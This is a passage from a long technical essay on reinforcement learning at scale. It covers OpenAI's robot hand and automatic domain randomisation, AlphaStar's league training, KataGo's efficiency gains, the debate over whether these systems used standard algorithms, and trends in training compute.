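The fully randomised policy's trials ranged from 1 to 50, so small differences between medians mean little, but the gap between 13 and 0 is convincing. Even the best-trained policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. With an eight-sided prism, a retrained policy had a median of 5 on the real hand. With a sphere, OpenAI got only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because it had not randomised how objects roll.

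More hardware made training faster. With eight times as many GPUs and CPU cores, the policy learned to reach an average of 20 targets in simulation about 5.5 times faster, and doubling the hardware again made learning to reach 40 about 1.8 times faster. Some gains had nothing to do with learning. One engineer consistently got better results with the same policy than colleagues did, and the team eventually discovered that the engineer's faster laptop was hiding a timing bug.

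Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that, "contrary to a common belief", existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms could solve complex problems in real-world robotics. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reports that Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist outside the team, was "kind of amazed".

### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI had wanted the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube since May 2017. A program did so in simulation within two months, but the real hand took until 2019. The cube's pieces rub, catch and flex in ways that OpenAI could not model accurately, and manually setting the randomisation ranges for the block had already taken months of trial and error.

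*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this manual work with automatic domain randomisation (ADR). Training starts in a single simulation with values calibrated to the real hand. In some episodes, ADR picks one property, such as the width of the cube, and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, while the other properties vary at random within theirs. ADR records how many goals the policy reaches and, after enough episodes at that end, averages the results. If the average is above a set threshold, ADR moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, ADR moves it back. By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 49 to 66 millimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

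Akkaya and colleagues measure how broad the randomisation is by averaging the logarithm of each range's width:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

Here d is the number of randomised properties. H rises by 0.69 when every range doubles in width. They tested ADR on the real hand with the original block task, again with ten trials per policy:

| Policy | Breadth, H | Mean targets | Median |
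| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dactyl, as tested in 2018 | – | 18.8 | 13 |
| The same policy, tested again in 2019 | – | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days' training | −0.35 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, 14 days' training | 0.13 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longest run | 0.39 | 32.0 | 42 |

The old policy probably did worse because OpenAI had changed the hand and its set-up since 2018. The two 14-day policies used the same compute and settings, so ADR accounts for the difference between them. However, OpenAI had tuned the manual ranges for the original hand and did not retune them after modifying it. ADR's advantage over careful manual tuning may therefore be smaller than this difference, though ADR also saves the work of tuning.

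Starting with narrow ranges also sped up learning. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly than those trained with ADR, and wider fixed ranges slowed them further.

### Success rates on the cube

For the cube, OpenAI used 64 GPUs and 29,440 CPU cores for several months, which gave the policy about 13,000 years of experience. OpenAI kept changing the network during that time, as it did with OpenAI Five. Each new network controlled the simulated hand while it learned to copy the old one's action probabilities and value estimates, a method OpenAI used instead of surgery.

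A conventional program, Kociemba's solver, worked out the moves. The policy carried them out by either flipping the cube to bring a new face to the top or turning the top face by 90 degrees. In the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble, which is about as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 43 steps, 26 of them turns and 17 flips. For most tests, OpenAI used a modified cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation:

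| Policy | Face angles from | Mean steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 14 days | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, longest run | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, longest run | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each policy had ten trials, so the 20% rate for the full scramble represents two successes. If every step were equally difficult, even a 20% chance of completing all 43 would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

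Akkaya and colleagues also tested the real hand under disturbances that had not appeared in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each condition, but the team did not count successes.

Averaged over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips took 4. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through a trial, flips slowed and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though performance never fully recovered. The network's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the policy must have adapted by updating its memory.

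### The dispute over "solving"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the work impressive but said that OpenAI had misrepresented it. His main complaint was that the hand had not learned how to solve the puzzle, according to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019). He also criticised the low success rate and the use of a cube with sensors, and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

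OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the announcement that Marcus criticised, did mention the solver and both success rates. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had focused on perception and dexterous manipulation because these were still difficult for machines. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called the criticism "bad faith", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik’s Cube one-handed has the AI community at war*.

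Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied that the company also had results without the sensors, though weaker ones. When Marcus said that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published results support Marcus, since none of the ten camera-only trials completed the full scramble. Marcus was also right that many readers would misunderstand the title. But computers could already choose the moves easily, so the difficult part was carrying them out with a general-purpose hand.

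### What the hand adds to the case for scale

OpenAI used the same implementation of PPO to train its Dota 2 agent and the robot hand that turned a block. Only the network, the rewards and the settings differed. Because the two tasks have little in common, this is good evidence that the algorithm was not specialised for games.

The robot hand is weaker evidence that scale is enough for robotics. PPO solved a simulated problem, and the policy worked on the real hand because the simulation was randomised. ADR did not change PPO's update, but it was a new method, and the cube results depended on it. Compute made broad randomisation practical. Scores on the cube also rose sharply between the 14-day ADR run and the longest one, which used four times the hardware for months, but OpenAI changed the network, the simulation and the training settings between the two runs. The hand was also far from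 general, as it needed further training for each new object.

### Why OpenAI stopped, and what came later

OpenAI ended its robotics research in October 2020. Zaremba explained the decision in a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast episode, *What could make AI conscious?*, saying that a lack of data was holding robotics back while other fields had plenty. The team had expected to go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but he now thought that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large existing dataset, provided "100X cheaper IQ points". He still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company would probably have continued. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, OpenAI said that other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress.

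Other groups kept training hands in simulation. *DeXtreme* (2022) repeated the block task without OpenAI's cage of cameras and allowed any target orientation, whereas Dactyl's targets always had a face pointing straight up. Later researchers found ways to simulate touch, which OpenAI had avoided. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes hands that use simulated touch to learn to rotate objects about several axes with the hand facing any direction, and pairs of hands that twist the lids off unfamiliar bottles. Some of the design is now done by language models. Eureka, a system that uses one, wrote reward functions that beat experts' versions in 83% of 29 simulated environments, and its successor, DrEureka, also chooses the randomisation ranges.

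Walking has progressed further than handling objects. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), simulation-trained reinforcement learning has led to widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, but manipulation within the hand "remains challenging". The paper attributes this to poor models of touch sensors and motors, and proposes simulating contact and motors more accurately. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them.

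Bob McGrew, who worked on both of OpenAI's hand projects and later became its head of research, sees more promise in building on pre-trained models. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he said his team had spent years on one problem, whereas a company such as Physical Intelligence could now spend months on many, including folding laundry and packing egg crates. He credited language models, which make tasks easier to describe to a robot, and better vision networks.

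## How AlphaStar combined human replays with a league of opponents

Zaremba's view that a model should first learn from existing data had a precedent in games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games before it began reinforcement learning. DeepMind then trained it against a league of opponents, some of which were there only to find its weaknesses.

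### Why self-play alone struggles

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy every enemy building, mostly without seeing what the opponent is doing. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, count about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a ten-minute game takes thousands of actions.

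Random exploration almost never finds a workable build order, because many units require a particular building, which in turn requires another. Calderone, Keet and colleagues (2017) trained standard deep reinforcement learning agents on the full game of *StarCraft II*. The agents made no significant progress, although they reached novice level on small exercises taken from the game. Even a competent agent has trouble changing strategy. If it has learned to fight with ground units, its first clumsy attempts to build and use aircraft make it lose more often, so training discourages them.

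Plain self-play also has trouble with strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an early attack beats a fast expansion of the economy, a fast expansion beats a heavy defence, and a heavy defence beats an early attack, each in 80% of games. An agent that attacks early and trains only against its latest self will learn to defend, then to expand, and then to attack early again. It returns to its original strategy even though each version beats the one before it in 80% of games.

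### Imitating human players

DeepMind took replays from the top 22% of ranked players. It summarised each player's strategy in a statistic, z, which records the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network learned to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far. In 10% of cases DeepMind left z blank, so the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

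Further training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 raised the network's win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96%. The Elite bot is the strongest built-in opponent that obeys the rules. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitation agents for the three races had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official server, higher than 84% of human players.

### Reinforcement learning close to human play

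Reinforcement learning starts from the imitation network, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human data continues to guide it in two ways. The agent is penalized when its action probabilities differ from those of the imitation network. In part of their training, the main agents also receive a z drawn at random from human games and get extra reward for following it. This keeps them practising strategies, such as using aircraft, that they would otherwise drop after a few bad results.

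As with Dactyl, the critic gets extra information during training. It sees both players' observations, including what the game hides from the agent.

To update the policy, DeepMind combined V-trace, IMPALA's correction for out-of-date data, with a new term, the upgoing policy update (UPGO). This term reinforces stretches of play that went better than the critic expected, even if the agent later threw the game away. It replaces the usual return with

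Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as the critic predicted, and Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) if it was worse.

Suppose the critic values four successive positions at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and the agent goes on to lose. The second action raised the value from 0.2 to 0.5, so the sum continues past it. The third lowered the value from 0.5 to −0.3, so the sum stops at 0.5. The first action therefore gets an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With the final result instead, the advantage would have been −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, and training would have discouraged a good action because of a later mistake.

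### How the league chooses opponents

DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of its agents, which made up the league. Fictitious self-play, one remedy for cycles, has an agent play all its past versions equally often. In the example above, each of the three strategies wins 50% of its games against an equal mixture of all three, so switching between them no longer helps. The agent can improve only by scouting and responding to what it finds, or by carrying out its strategy better.

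Equal mixing wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play instead chooses opponent B with probability

(1 − x_B)^p / Σ (1 − x_C)^p

where x is the agent's win rate against each opponent, the sum runs over all candidates C, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. With p = 2, an agent that currently expands would get these opponents:

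| Opponent in the league | Agent's win rate | Plain self-play | Equal mixing | Prioritised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early attack | 20% | 0% | 33% | 69% |
| Fast expansion | 50% | 100% | 33% | 27% |
| Heavy defence | 80% | 0% | 33% | 4% |

If the agent learns to spot early attacks and beat them 60% of the time, their share of its games falls to 36% and it plays the other two more often. This weighting pushes the agent to raise its worst win rate, whereas playing every opponent equally often rewards a high average that may hide a serious weakness.

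Matchmaking cannot help if no agent in the league attacks early. Without the first row of the table, the agent would win an average of 65% of its games and look strong. DeepMind therefore added main exploiters, which start from the imitation network and play only against the main agents. An exploiter that discovers the early attack would win 80% of its games. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or runs out of time, the system adds a copy of it to the league and resets the exploiter to the imitation network. The main agents then face the early attack often because they lose to it.

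League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Each time the system saves a copy of a league exploiter, there is a 25% chance that it resets the agent. The main agents never reset. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against the whole league with the prioritised weighting, and 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents that they can no longer beat.

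### Training and ranking

The league consisted of three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, trained for 44 days. Google DeepMind (2019) stated that the process was fully automated and started only from imitation agents, so the final agents, unlike OpenAI Five, did not build on earlier reinforcement learning runs. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate in *TStarBot-X* that the twelve agents together used 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores to run 192,000 games at once. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the TPUs alone would cost about $3.2 million at 2022 cloud prices, excluding any tuning or evaluation.

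AlphaStar then played anonymously on the official server. It reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. These ratings placed it at Grandmaster level with all three races and above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked European players. A preliminary version had won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018, though critics objected to its camera view and speed. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher outside the project, told Scientific American that he had not expected such a result for perhaps another couple of years.

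### Without human data or exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each part in a smaller set-up, with one map, Protoss against Protoss and no exploiters unless stated. They tested human data by adding its uses one at a time:

| Training | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
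| With the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| With the human strategy statistics as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, the Very Easy bot 418 and the Elite bot 603. Without human data, the agent would lose about three games in four to the Very Easy bot. Human games also contributed heavily during reinforcement learning, after the agent had learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, while continuing to use human data during that training added another 520.

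These runs lasted 10 billion steps, about 5% of the 190 billion or so that each agent in the full league processed at 50,000 steps a second for 44 days. They don't rule out that an agent could learn from scratch with far more compute. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from scratch, though with intermediate rewards. AlphaStar's human data partly served the same purpose as those rewards, by guiding the agent long before it could win.

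The results for self-play are more mixed. Starting from human data, self-play alone reached 1,519 points, almost as many as the 1,540 for an even mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents, while prioritised opponents alone reached only 1,273. But self-play alone led to more forgetting, as its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, the agent trained with both kinds of exploiter should beat the one trained with neither in about 76% of games. But the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full system, which may have favoured agents that had trained against exploiters.

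Vinyals and colleagues also confirmed that the cycles exist in the full league. Among its Protoss players, they counted about 3 million three-way cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies.

The learning rule also affected how often the agent won. In tests against fixed opponents, an agent using V-trace for both policy and critic won 49% of its games. Replacing the critic's corrected targets with uncorrected ones raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Hiding the opponent's observations from the critic cut the win rate from 82% to 22%, a larger effect than either change to the learning rule.

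AlphaStar is therefore mixed evidence for the claim that existing algorithms scale. DeepMind gave a largely familiar actor-critic method an enormous amount of compute, and the result surprised people in the field. But in the ablations, much of its strength depended on human games and a new way of choosing opponents, neither of which comes from running a standard algorithm for longer.

### What cheaper agents showed

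Later projects tested how much of that compute was necessary. At Tencent, Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Zerg, with about a thirtieth of the original's learning speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. To keep the league varied, the team started some exploiters from networks trained on particular human strategies and wrote rules for a few decisions, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft. After 57 days on 144 graphics processors, their agent won 24–0 against two Master players and 11–1 against two Grandmasters.

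Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) used no hand-written rules in *SCC*. Each of their agents processed about 800 steps a second and gained 30 years of experience, compared with 50,000 steps a second and 200 years for each AlphaStar agent. In June 2020 their system beat two top professionals 2–0 each, though only in Terran against Terran on one map. It used PPO in place of V-trace and UPGO. Han and colleagues also found little difference between V-trace and PPO over five days of training, so AlphaStar's exact update rule was probably not essential.

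Wang and colleagues kept both human data and the league, but they could use fewer replays. At the same batch size, training on 4,638 games gave about the same peak win rate against the Elite bot as training on 105,034. They found ordinary self-play insufficient and kept all three kinds of agent. To save training time, they started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen human strategy.

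Tencent's ROA-Star took that idea further. DeepMind had interpreted the falling performance of its main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues reimplemented AlphaStar and suggested another explanation: exploiters left to explore freely can no longer find a strong opponent's weaknesses. They gave exploiters specific strategies to pursue, and their agent won 35 of 65 games against four professionals who could play it repeatedly. They claim to have used "orders of magnitude" less computing than AlphaStar, but by their own figures each agent ran about a seventh as many games at once and learned at more than a fifth of the speed.

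Agents trained only on replays can also outperform pure imitation. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a fixed set of 1.4 million human games with no self-play. Their best agent learned to predict human actions and who would win, then used the predicted winner to improve its choice of actions. It beat AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent in 90% of games. Several other methods for learning from fixed data did no better than plain imitation.

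By 2026, language models could beat the built-in bots without a league or any StarCraft training of their own. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the game's interface and an empty file, with no replays. In three sessions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that won 16, 5 and 12 games, out of 16 each time, against the strongest cheating bot, which Wang and colleagues' finished agent had beaten at least 96% of the time. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 set plans for a faster model that chose the actions. The system won both games against the strongest bot that doesn't cheat and lost its only game at the next level. Its four wins overall cost an average of $3.71 each.

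These systems probably avoid much of the exploration problem because their language models were trained on text about build orders and tactics. If so, they still depend on human knowledge, in the form of text instead of replays. Neither paper reports tests against ranked players, so the results don't show that a league is unnecessary at Grandmaster level.

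## Whether the successful systems used standard algorithms

Of the five systems, only OpenAI Five and the robot hand used a learning rule published before the project began, PPO, without changing its core update. By that test, the algorithms of AlphaGo Zero, IMPALA and AlphaStar were not standard:

| System | Already published | New in the project | Built for the task | Core update unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
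| AlphaGo Zero | Tree search, residual networks, self-play | Training the network on its own searches | Rules of Go, board symmetries | No |
| IMPALA | A3C's policy gradient and critic | V-trace, separate actors and learner | Very little | No, though V-trace matches A3C's targets on fresh data |
| OpenAI Five | PPO, LSTM, self-play | Surgery, large-scale training system | Rewards, inputs, scripts for items and courier | Yes |
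| Robot hand | PPO, LSTM, domain randomisation | Automatic domain randomisation, for the cube | Calibrated simulator, rewards, program that chose the cube's moves | Yes |
| AlphaStar | V-trace, imitation, fictitious self-play | UPGO, exploiters | Strategy statistics from human games | No |

Even for OpenAI Five, whether the algorithm already existed depends on when the project started. OpenAI had a one-on-one Dota agent that could beat the game's bots in March 2017, four months before it published PPO. PPO therefore came before the five-player agent but after the Dota project began. However, OpenAI tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, so it was not made for Dota.

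### The case that they were standard

In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". This conclusion depended on both scale and a reasonable way of exploring, and much of what OpenAI built by hand for Dota was meant to provide that exploration.

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) makes a similar case about the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. She teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, and her students already know most of the program's "fairly standard pieces". One of them is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Without search, the network trained only to imitate humans won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, and 85% after further training with REINFORCE. Dean says the new idea was to add trained networks to the tree search that Go programs already used.

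Dean's description fits the 2016 program better than AlphaGo Zero, which replaced REINFORCE with learning from search. AlphaGo Zero can also be broken down into known parts, which *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists as residual networks, a single network for policy and value, and Expert Iteration. But nearly every new algorithm combines older ideas, so if new combinations count as "existing", almost every algorithm does. In AlphaGo Zero the combination was the learning rule itself, and Expert Iteration, which has essentially the same rule, beat the older policy gradient at Hex.

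### What OpenAI built by hand

OpenAI Five's learning rule was standard, but its rewards relied on the team's knowledge of Dota. Berner and colleagues list more than 20 rewards and penalties, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
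| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | One hero |

Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, so a barracks destroyed after half an hour is worth 1.3. OpenAI did this because heroes grow much stronger during a game and earn more reward late in it, so training would otherwise have neglected the early game. The agent also loses reward when its opponents gain it. The team set these values at the start of the project and later made only minor changes.

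OpenAI added the lane penalty because the agents had learned to move as a group of five along one of the three lanes, the paths between the bases. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. When it later tested training without the assignments, it found that they had provided little benefit.

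Throughout the project, scripts decided for the agent which items to buy, which to keep ready for use and in what order to improve each hero's abilities. They also controlled the courier. During training, OpenAI varied the purchases at random, partly by adding items that people often buy for the same hero. These additions were the system's only use of data from human games. A separate program chose the heroes by searching through all 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, using the agent's estimates of its chance of winning each matchup.

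Berner and colleagues believe that the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but they saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman. Handing a decision over to the agent was also risky, because it could learn never to use a new action before it discovered the rare situations where that action helps. AlphaStar's designers handled similar decisions, such as the order of buildings, with statistics from human games. Both projects gave their agents human knowledge about what to buy or build.

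### Training on wins alone

To test whether the agents needed the extra rewards, OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one game that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than usual and partly levelled off midway. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best one-on-one bot reached 90. However, the win-only bot trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, compared with 60,000 and 256 for the best bot, so the gap in final skill may be partly due to hardware.

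In a small five-player experiment, Berner and colleagues also rewarded the agent only for the result of the game and lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent reached a rating of 155, well above the roughly 105 of OpenAI's hand-written program but far below the champion agent's 254. It played the early game less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end, when it was closer to its only reward.

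These experiments suggest that shaped rewards mainly saved computation. PPO could learn much of Dota without them, although the five-player run probably still used the scripts, since it otherwise kept the usual settings. If the tenfold slowdown also applied to the full five-player agent, Rerun would have needed about 20 months instead of two. Nobody has tested whether an agent rewarded only for winning would reach the world champions' level.

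### What DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied the rules, the board's symmetries, tree search and convolution, which lets a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari agent had no tree search and had to learn from the screen, the score and the available controls. Marcus assumed that this agent could not have mastered Go without changes, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

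Later programs left out some of these parts. Silver and colleagues built AlphaZero without using the board's symmetries, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. MuZero could look ahead without using the rules. But both programs kept tree search and convolution, the two parts Marcus considered most important.

Marcus's argument is strong against the claim that AlphaGo Zero learned from a blank slate, but much weaker against the claim that existing algorithms scale, because tree search and convolution were both existing methods. He argued that someone has to choose the right methods for the problem. He also warned that success at games where both players see everything might not carry over to games with hidden information. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later succeeded at such games without tree search, but with other built-in help.

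### How much of PPO's performance comes from PPO

OpenAI's public code for PPO contains many details that the original paper barely mentions or leaves out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine of them. For example, the code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales the agent's observations and starts the network with specially chosen weights.

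To measure the effect of these details, Engstrom and colleagues added them to TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which limits each policy change with a more expensive calculation. They also removed them from PPO, and separately removed PPO's clip. The scores are average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks:

| Update rule | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
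| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the clip | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO as usually run scores much higher than plain TRPO on all three tasks. Giving TRPO the same kind of implementation details closes about half the gap on Walker2d and 90% of it on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the clip is not necessary for high performance. That is a little too strong for Walker2d, where removing the clip lowered the score by 13% even after they searched for the best combination of details to use without it.

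In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested more than 50 such choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention this setting. The learning rule also mattered. PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth, while the plain policy gradient and V-trace's policy update did worse on all five. The researchers attribute PPO's advantage to its better handling of data that goes out of date when an agent learns from it several times.

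Both studies used tasks much smaller than Dota. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps, fewer than OpenAI Five processed in a single batch at its peak. It is therefore uncertain how much each detail mattered at OpenAI Five's scale, though that system rescaled its rewards and observations in similar ways. The PPO that OpenAI scaled up included a set of coding practices as well as the published equation. Most of those practices were also public, so they are stronger evidence against the importance of PPO's exact formula than against the claim that existing methods were enough.

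### The same strength in Go for a fiftieth of the compute

Other groups rebuilt AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, lists several of these programs, including Facebook's ELF OpenGo, Tencent's PhoenixGo and Leela, a community project. Their success shows that the method did not depend on anything DeepMind kept secret, but following it closely took a lot of computation. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 years on one of Google's TPUs, which are different chips, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

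Wu's own program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors of the same type, or 1.4 processor-years. It won between 60% and 64% of the games in three matches of 400. KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic loop but changed many parts of it. Wu removed these changes one at a time in two-day runs and estimated how much each had sped up learning:

| Change | Speed-up | Specific to Go? |
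| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65× | Yes |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× | No |
| Hand-designed inputs and two small shortcuts | 1.55× | Yes |
| Varying the length of the search | 1.37× | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No |
| Forcing exploration, then removing it from the training targets | 1.25× | No |

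Predicting ownership helps because a win or loss does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. Varying the search length gives the network more finished games to learn from. At first, KataGo ran a full search of 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and a fast search of 100 on the rest. That averages 225 positions a move, so the same amount of searching produces about 2.7 times as many games as running a full search on every move. KataGo trains only on the moves with a full search, so the network still learns from good searches.

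The speed-ups from the general changes multiply to about 3.6 and those from the Go-specific changes to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that some changes help more in longer runs and that differences in engineering account for part of the rest. KataGo also started with small networks and enlarged them during training, which probably saved computation.

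KataGo shows that DeepMind's algorithm could master Go but was far from efficient. A better algorithm could have removed much of the need for DeepMind's hardware, so computation was a bottleneck only for the methods people had at the time. More computation still helped after the algorithm improved. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks were stronger after more than 15,000 processor-days of training, about 29 times the 513 used for the original KataGo.

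New designs still matter in other games. Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. It beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. It learned from 163 million games of self-play, but Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes its main advantage to a second network that predicts the hidden pieces, which makes searching ahead practical.

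### Which version of the claim survives

The strict claim that a published learning rule needed only more computation is false for AlphaGo Zero, IMPALA and AlphaStar. It is true for OpenAI Five and the robot hand only if "algorithm" means the update rule and excludes the rewards, scripts and simulators used with it.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that well-known families of methods, such as policy gradients, actor-critic learning and tree search, were enough once researchers adapted them and ran them at large scale. OpenAI Five succeeded without a hierarchy of goals, and SCC beat StarCraft professionals without AlphaStar's exact update, though in a narrower test.

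This version has to include OpenAI's condition about exploration. More computation helps an agent only if some of its attempts lead to useful feedback, and most of these projects needed something extra to get it. OpenAI used detailed rewards for Dota and the robot hand, AlphaStar learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero used tree search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone. IMPALA scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where it had no comparable help.

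## How skill grows with compute in games and simulated control

A few famous successes cannot show how much skill extra compute adds, because each project also changed its code as it grew and teams rarely disclose failed runs. The best-known compute trend, from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (often called "AI and Compute"), doesn't show this either, because it tracks the compute used for prominent results, not how much the results improved.

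### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI counted a network's operations directly where it could, in addition to estimating compute from hardware and training time. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. OpenAI doubled this because each step is two operations, tripled it to cover learning as well as prediction, and multiplied it by the 1.2 million training images and the 90 passes through them. This gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, close to the 0.0058 estimated from hardware and training time.

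AlphaGo Zero was the highest point in OpenAI's training-compute trend, at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. That is roughly 300,000 times AlexNet's total and implies a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. In data up to 2022, the doubling time since 2012 was 5.7 months, or a little over fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's steeper trend depended heavily on DeepMind's board-game programs. The next-largest system in its published calculations, a neural translation program, used 79 petaflop/s-days.

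OpenAI attributed most of the growth in compute to researchers running more chips in parallel. Before 2016, splitting the data among more chips brought diminishing returns. Very large batches later increased the number of chips that could be used efficiently for some tasks, by an amount that depends on how noisy the gradient is.

### The gradient noise scale

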